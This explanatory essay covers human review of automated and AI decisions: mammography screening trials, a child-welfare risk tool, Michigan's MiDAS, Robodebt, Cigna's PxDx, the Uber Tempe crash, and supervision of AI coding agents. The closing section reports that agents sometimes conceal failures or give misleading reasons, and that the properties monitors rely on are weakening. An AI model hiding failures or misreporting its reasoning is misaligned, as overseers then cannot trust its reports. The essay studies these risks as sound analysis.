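Germany also uses double reading, but the two radiologists judge each scan independently. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could choose to use AI. Both radiologists still read every scan.

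The software tagged the least suspicious scans, a little over half of the total, as "normal" before the radiologist read them. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5% but did not show the radiologist which ones at first. If the radiologist judged one of them unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this feature a "safety net".

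The radiologist has therefore already formed an opinion when the alert appears, unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment with wrong suggestions. Because the alert can only prompt a radiologist to look again for cancer, a false alert may waste time or lead to an unnecessary recall, but it can't lead them to dismiss a cancer they have found.

Among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, the alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists rejected it on 1,156 and accepted it on 1,077. Consensus conferences then agreed to recall 541 of these women, 204 of whom had breast cancer. About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

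Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. The true number may be slightly lower, because the other radiologist might have spotted some of them. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

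These comparisons are weaker evidence than MASAI's because nobody randomised the scans. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each one. Some looked at the AI's tag first, read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer, and switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because it had better tools for examining them, so the AI group contained more easy scans. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

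The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). The researchers adjusted for the AI's "normal" tag and for which radiologists read the scan. They also tested their method on a comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and it correctly found almost no effect. Still, no adjustment can fully account for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist switching viewers because a scan looked difficult. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

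The alerts provide a partial check on the adjusted result, because they can be traced to individual diagnoses. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. But more than half of that gain came from non-invasive cancers, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in MASAI. The study was published without results on interval cancers.

### AI as a second or third reader

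A hospital can also have the AI read scans separately and combine its results with the radiologists'. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared several such combinations on the same scans. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

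MASAI and PRAIM show that AI improved or preserved an existing process, but they had no AI-only group, so they don't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI. ScreenTrustCAD gives a rough estimate of this, since adding one radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found by about 6%.

ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader alongside the usual two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent a scan to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared it. Hiding the results protects the radiologists' first judgments from the AI's influence. The three readers together found more cancers than double reading alone, but this setup saves the radiologists no reading and can add work for the consensus conference.

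The United Kingdom is preparing a much larger test of AI as the second reader, a trial called EDITH with a planned 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

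Unlike radiologists, who can look for a cancer in the image itself, child-welfare hotline staff have to judge a family they have never met. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

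The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong information, often a zero where a family had a history. Most of the scores workers saw were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how workers respond to wrong scores, because deliberately showing false scores for real children would have been unethical. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers saw and did.

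The workers often did not follow scores that were wrong. They screened in almost 60% of cases that displayed a score between 11 and 15 but should have had a higher one, compared with about 30% of other cases displayed in that range. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score appeared. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of cases that displayed the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that displayed it.

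The mistaken label probably led to some unnecessary investigations, but that 57% is not an error rate. A family whose correct score was 16 may well have needed a visit, and the score was only one of the things the workers had to consider.

The workers had two sources of information that the fault did not affect: the call, which the tool did not use, and the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. The tool gave them a score without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the information behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

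A worker who ignored the tool would have produced much the same pattern, because the call and the records would have pointed towards the correct level of risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the tool had changed decisions, and found that it had. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share that workers screened in rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. The workers seem to have used the score without depending on it.

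Visits to the families support many of these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The county learned much less about families it did not investigate, so the study can't show how many children in danger the workers missed.

### What the settings have in common

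The radiologists and hotline workers already knew how to do the job without AI. Unlike the refund clerk, who reads only the AI's summary, they also had evidence of their own. A radiologist could look at a harmless shadow that the software had marked, and a hotline worker could open the file when the software left out a family's history.

In the screening studies, the AI mainly showed people where to look, and people decided what they saw. The hotline's mandatory label came closer to determining the decision, but workers and their supervisors still rejected it in a third of cases. Biopsies, cancer registries and home visits later provided a check on many of the decisions, though the hotline's check was incomplete.

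None of these studies varied the workers' training or their access to evidence, so they can't show which feature mattered most. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original information and experience working without the tool were important, and ask whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

The benefits could also change with time. In MASAI, the increase in cancer detection was 20% at the first analysis and 29% at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more. Growing trust can improve results while the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that good results could also lead to over-reliance. The trial lasted less than two years, which is too short to rule out the kind of deskilling that may have occurred in colonoscopy.

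### Cancers that the AI scores as low-risk

Like selective referral, sorting moves human attention away from cases that the AI wrongly rates as safe. A woman whose cancer receives a score of 2 does not benefit from the extra cancers found in other women.

Removing a radiologist can mean missing cancers that this radiologist would have found. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) makes it possible to estimate how many. It examined 949 cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found by double reading, and the AI gave 69 of them a score below 10. In 21 of these 69 cases, only one of the two radiologists had been suspicious. If only one radiologist had read the scans scored below 10, about half of the 21 cancers would have been missed. That is roughly 1% of the 949, far less than MASAI's gain in detection.

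This estimate assumes that the remaining radiologist reads as carefully as before, which may not be true if the screen already shows "low risk". In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal", while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The tag may therefore have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, although chance and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the gap. Even 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts.

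MASAI tested the trade-off more directly, because its count of interval cancers included cancers in women whose scans the AI had scored as low-risk. Any additional misses among those scans did not push the total beyond the 20% margin. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports removing the second reader from low-risk scans but does not show that it is safe to remove the first.

Removing both readers would save far more work. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading scans scoring 1 to 7 to find one cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 57%, and the AI group would have lost only 20 of the 1,679 cancers, the ones radiologists found among those scans. The calculation used past data, and no radiologist worked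 that way.

AI is less helpful with the cancers that people already miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) used Norwegian scans to test the version of the AI used in MASAI. It gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, but its result for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

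Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, so neither a person nor an AI could have found them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists looked back at 46 interval cancers on a more detailed, layered type of mammogram and judged that 41% had shown no sign of cancer. An AI had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11.

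Average results can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI works badly. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, while those without it found 40. The difference could easily be chance, but it runs against the overall trend. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool for mammography* (2026) looked at women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI had marked the correct place in only three of the 18 cancers that screening had missed in these women.

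These estimates all assume that the AI keeps working as it did in the study. The Allegheny fault changed the scores without warning and made some high-risk families look safe. Because a worker still handled every call, about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores were investigated. If the county had used the tool to close low-scoring calls automatically, nobody would have checked those scores against the call and the family's real history.

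## What happens when a person is placed inside an automated process?

The radiologists and hotline workers were doing their jobs before they had the software. In four other well-documented cases, an organisation built the process around a machine and either removed the people who used to check each case or kept one person at the end. The cases are a Michigan program that accused people of unemployment fraud, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, a system the American insurer Cigna uses to refuse medical claims, and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

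The first three used fixed rules, not AI that learns from data. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called the state's program "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But like anyone who reviews an AI's output, the people around it had to notice a wrong result and stop it in time.

| | Last person who could stop an error | Time available | If that person did nothing |
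|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (MiDAS) | In most cases, the accused claimant | 10 or 14 days | The agency found fraud and collected the money |
| Australia (Robodebt) | The welfare recipient | Until a deadline, for pay records several years old | The department raised a debt from averaged income |
| Cigna (PxDx) | A doctor employed by the insurer | 1.2 seconds on average | The refusal waited for a signature |
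| Tempe | The safety driver | 5.6 seconds from first detection | The car drove on |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. When an employer's records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they didn't reply, the rules treated them as having lied. Some answers led to the same finding even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.

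The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. One claimant owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the program sent a demand for payment, and the agency could then take the claimant's tax refunds and part of their wages.

The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. A University of Michigan (2024) explainer still gives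 it as the system's error rate.

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS could not judge intent, yet it made findings of intentional fraud.

The lower reversal rate among referred cases suggests that the investigators helped. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency did not explain how it chose which cases to refer, so the investigators may have received the stronger ones. They may also have had better information, since the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes these cases as involving contact with the claimant.

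Even so, 44% is a high reversal rate for accusations that a person had handled. Much of it came from a rule that spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $300 every week, including the weeks on benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. The agency had applied this rule in 72% of the reversals, or about a third of all the cases. To correct the error, an investigator needed weekly figures from the employer, which the agency often had trouble getting.

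The court's opinion also explains that staff who decided cases applied the same decision rules as the program, so a staff member's name on a file did not amount to a check. In one claimant's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The claimant testified that the agency had mailed the questionnaire to an old address. The claimant later phoned with a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 the agency found fraud and demanded almost $7,000. Two years later, the claimant won a late appeal.

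In another file, it is hard to tell whether a person made the decisions. The agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but according to the log, the program closed the cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

CSG Government Solutions, a consultant to the agency, had suggested that MiDAS should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review each one. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the program. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, which would have given examiners another reason not to overrule the program.

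### Robodebt and the missing phone call

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with tax records. Until 2015, its officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe the old procedure in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, generally wrote to the employer for payroll records. The officer could divide the person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights only after trying every other means.

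Australia's Robodebt scheme made this last resort the default. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints much of the overview from the public inquiry into the scheme. After pilots in 2015, the scheme went fully online in September 2016 and sent about 20,000 letters a week. If a recipient didn't reply, or only confirmed the total their employer had reported, the system averaged the income and raised a debt wherever the average was too high.

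The averages were often wrong because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly declares no income while on benefits for the other half. The year's A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing.

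In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. Some people had moved house since they last claimed. The letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online, and officers had instructions to send callers to the website. By late January 2017, the system had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

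Robodebt in effect moved the job of checking from officers, who had the legal power to demand payroll records, to recipients, who did not. Recipients had to account for pay from up to six years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

According to Information Age, the Royal Commission concluded that removing people from the process was one of the main reasons Robodebt did so much damage. But in 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when nobody replied. An officer who followed that procedure would have produced the same kind of wrong debt as the computer. The request to the employer had protected people under the old system, and the manual version no longer required it.

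The department would have needed many more staff to continue the old procedure at the new scale. It expected to make about 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as its officers had completed in a year. The predicted savings depended on completing most of them without an officer.

A second human check, on the scheme as a whole, also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated the scheme from January to April 2017, far longer than any officer had for one case. It concluded that the scheme complied with the law, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers.

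Deception only partly explains the failure. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier legal advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning with an explanation of why it no longer applied. The Royal Commission considered that explanation untrue and said it made no sense. Yet in July 2017 Meers and colleagues, who worked for the Ombudsman, wrote that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had.

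The scheme ended shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. By then, 526,000 people had received debt notices, according to Information Age. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

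### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a nurse and then a company doctor used to look at such claims. Former executives told ProPublica that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small bill without reviewing it.

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", made it much cheaper for Cigna to refuse claims. A computer checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs refusals in batches. ProPublica's 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, based on internal records and interviews with former staff, found that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each,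 or about 100 hours in total. One doctor signed 121,000 refusals in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed.

According to former employees, Cigna's doctors did not see the patients' records, so looking at the same screen for longer would have done little good. Cigna also sent the doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared these cases. Their signatures met a formal requirement for human review, but they had no medical evidence they could use to disagree.

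Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. It also rejected the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions. The former doctors said the figures on the internal spreadsheet counted only refusals. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved.

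Speed alone does not prove that the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, said it identified claims the company had a right to refuse. A doctor's review can add something only when the list of accepted diagnoses is wrong for a particular patient, and a doctor who sees only the mismatch can't tell when that happens.

That seems to have happened to one patient whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer read the medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

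Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. According to a later ProPublica article on a congressional inquiry, about one in five refusals of a different kind, under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans for older people, were appealed, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. If PxDx appeals succeeded as often, a 5% appeal rate on 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals. The other 288,000 refusals would stand, whether right or wrong.

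The small sums involved help explain why the company wanted the system and why patients rarely fought it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. It added the test, although it had predicted "a negative customer experience" in its own presentation.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that it broke a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review. In March 2025 the federal court dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed, but did not settle whether the reviews were lawful.

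### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Software was driving the car, and a safety driver behind the wheel could brake or steer at any time. This was a human-on-the-loop design, because the car would keep going unless the driver intervened.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified the object in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the object's earlier movements, so it failed to predict that Herzberg would cross the car's path.

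When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking, and relied on the driver to act. But the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, with about four metres to go. The driver had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

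Uber had also removed other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining person had to watch an uneventful road for hours, a task much like the ones in which vigilance declines.

The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency.

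### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the person's expense.

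Elish developed the idea from two earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve was stuck open, but a light seemed to show operators that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Public accounts of both accidents focused more on the mistakes of the people at the controls than on the design that had put them in that position.

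The legal outcome in Tempe resembles Elish's description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The term only partly fits the Tempe crash. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view of the road, and watching it was the whole job. Someone who looks at a phone while supervising a test car deserves some blame. But Uber chose to rely on one person's unbroken attention, which made a lapse likely, and the criminal law punished only the lapse.

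The Cigna doctors are also a partial fit. Their names appeared on letters about decisions a computer had effectively made, and one patient first suspected the doctor who had signed. But as professionals, they could have refused to sign without seeing a file, even if the company's scorecard discouraged refusing.

In Michigan and Australia, no reviewer was involved closely enough in most decisions to be held responsible for them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law. In a separate case, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not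 refer the two Australian officials to prosecutors, because it lacked enough evidence that a criminal court could use. The claimants and recipients, who faced automated accusations of fraud or of failing to declare income, had the least control.

### Would a person have helped?

MiDAS and Robodebt are the usual examples of the harm caused by removing people. In PxDx and the Tempe crash, a person was present but did not prevent the harm. In all four cases, the outcome depended on the work people did or stopped doing. Robodebt dropped the request to the employer, and an official who merely approved its averages would have protected nobody. PxDx kept the doctor's signature but no longer had the doctor read the file.

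People who handle cases can also notice that a rule is wrong, which matters more than correcting one result. The averaging rules in Michigan and Australia repeated the same mistake thousands of times. An officer who phoned ten employers and found ten false debts would have had good reason to suspect the method, but would also have needed someone to tell. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and an outside body to audit automated decisions. Michigan passed a law against fraud findings based only on a computer's comparison of records.

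Both agencies could have avoided many of their errors without hiring reviewers, by not recording a debt or a finding of fraud when someone failed to reply. This would also have let off some people who owed money and ignored the letters. The harsher default appealed to the agencies because when the facts were uncertain, the person lost out rather than the agency.

In Tempe, the car's factory-installed automatic braking might have worked better than the person. Volvo's simulations for the investigators suggested that it would have prevented the collision in most versions of the scene. Uber had reason to disable it, since two systems controlling the same brakes could interfere with each other. But disabling it left a distracted driver as the only safeguard against an error in Uber's software.

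### Reviewers who caught the error

These cases became known because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often human checks succeed. When a safety driver brakes in time or a claims doctor rejects a wrong refusal, the result is a test log entry or a paid bill, and journalists and courts rarely hear about it. A crash that reaches an inquiry is almost by definition one that the safety driver failed to prevent, even if drivers prevent hundreds of others.

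Reports of this kind are better at showing why a particular check could not work than at measuring how often it failed. It doesn't take a large sample to conclude that a doctor can't apply medical judgment to a patient's file without having it. But the Cigna report can't show what share of the company's refusals a careful doctor would have reversed.

Michigan's figures come closest to a measurement, because the state re-examined tens of thousands of decisions, including many that nobody had complained about. But the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so it left out false accusations that investigators had reviewed and dropped.

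This omission matters because the investigators could have caught most of the wrong accusations or none of them. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong when they reached the investigators, the same share as among the computer's own findings. If the investigators dropped 73 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, 12 of the remaining 27 would be wrong. That is 44%, the rate the state found, and the investigators would have caught 86% of the wrong accusations. But if the agency had sent investigators only the stronger cases, of which 44% were already wrong, they could have approved every one and produced the same rate without catching any errors.

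## How does review change when AI agents write code and take actions?

Cigna's doctors and Michigan's investigators had one finished decision to check at a time. An AI agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. If the refund office lets its AI email customers, correct their records and send payments, the clerk has to judge a chain of actions, some of which have already taken effect.

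Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its own mistakes, completes 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Copying customer records into a test folder may be routine, and so may publishing a test folder, but an agent that does both has leaked the records. A reviewer who approves one step at a time could easily approve both.

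Reviewers can rarely read everything they would need to follow an agent closely: its plan, its written reasoning, the commands it gave to other software, its messages to other agents and its final output. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this material is dense and can mislead, because agents sometimes conceal a failure or give reasons that did not drive their actions.

The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user. An engineer who asks for a new feature wants it built, and has to interrupt other work to check whether the agent is building it safely. The refund clerk, by contrast, has no personal stake in the outcome of a claim.

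### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that the current design of agents weakens the oversight it depends on. Developers build agents to display whatever the system produces rather than what a person needs to judge it. Users can't keep up, so they take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. The more they do this, the less they practise the analysis that checking requires, so according to the paper, overseeing agents makes people worse at it.

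Training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals may produce more such summaries, even if no developer intends it, and users may then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but do not show it happening in a deployed system.

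They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it.

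Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and fuller logs would help, but argue that they wouldn't solve the problem. An explanation can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment, and takes attention that a tired user doesn't have. Better software also can't give an engineer more time or the knowledge to judge the work. This is their most convincing reply to an objection, because it holds even if supervising agents does no lasting damage to anyone's skills.

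The last objection is that people will no longer need to watch agents once developers have aligned them, that is, made them reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this to be achievable, and that an agent trained on careless approvals will learn from the carelessness. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

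The evidence that people supervise agents poorly is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even early in a session. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for a lasting loss mainly on users' own accounts, research on older kinds of automation and early studies of people who write with AI. Whether such a loss occurs deserves a proper test, since Anthropic says people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

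### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code and other agents built on the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. The median Claude Code turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January.

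New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop.

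That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a correction. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users corrected Claude or gave it missing technical information. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude or give it missing information in about 3% of turns. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

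People were less involved in the most complex work. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In this form of selective referral, the agent decides when to ask, so it won't alert the user to mistakes it doesn't suspect.

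In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions on its API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether its customers' staff checked the work later.

These figures are from before auto mode became Claude Code's default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. One of Zhou's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning.

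Engineers in the same article still check some actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll company Gusto, verifies every step when an agent can change live systems. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages to people without approval. All three focus their checks on actions that are hard to undo or affect someone else. Anthropic published the article to promote the feature, so it is better evidence of how some engineers work than of how effective the arrangement is.

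### Who still reads the code?

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before merging it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

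Total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The last three rows of the table apply the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
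| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | About 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | About 99 |

People did more review work even though the percentages fell. Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra work by approving twice as many as before without comment.

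Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones received slightly more human comments and were about as likely to have a human reviewer. Review declined because of the amount of code, so teaching reviewers to be more suspicious of AI would not have solved the problem.

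The study found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and there was no clear rise in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. Perhaps many of the old reviews had never caught much, or the AI reviewers caught problems that people no longer did. But these measures don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. A company that reads less of its code may also take longer to find problems in it.

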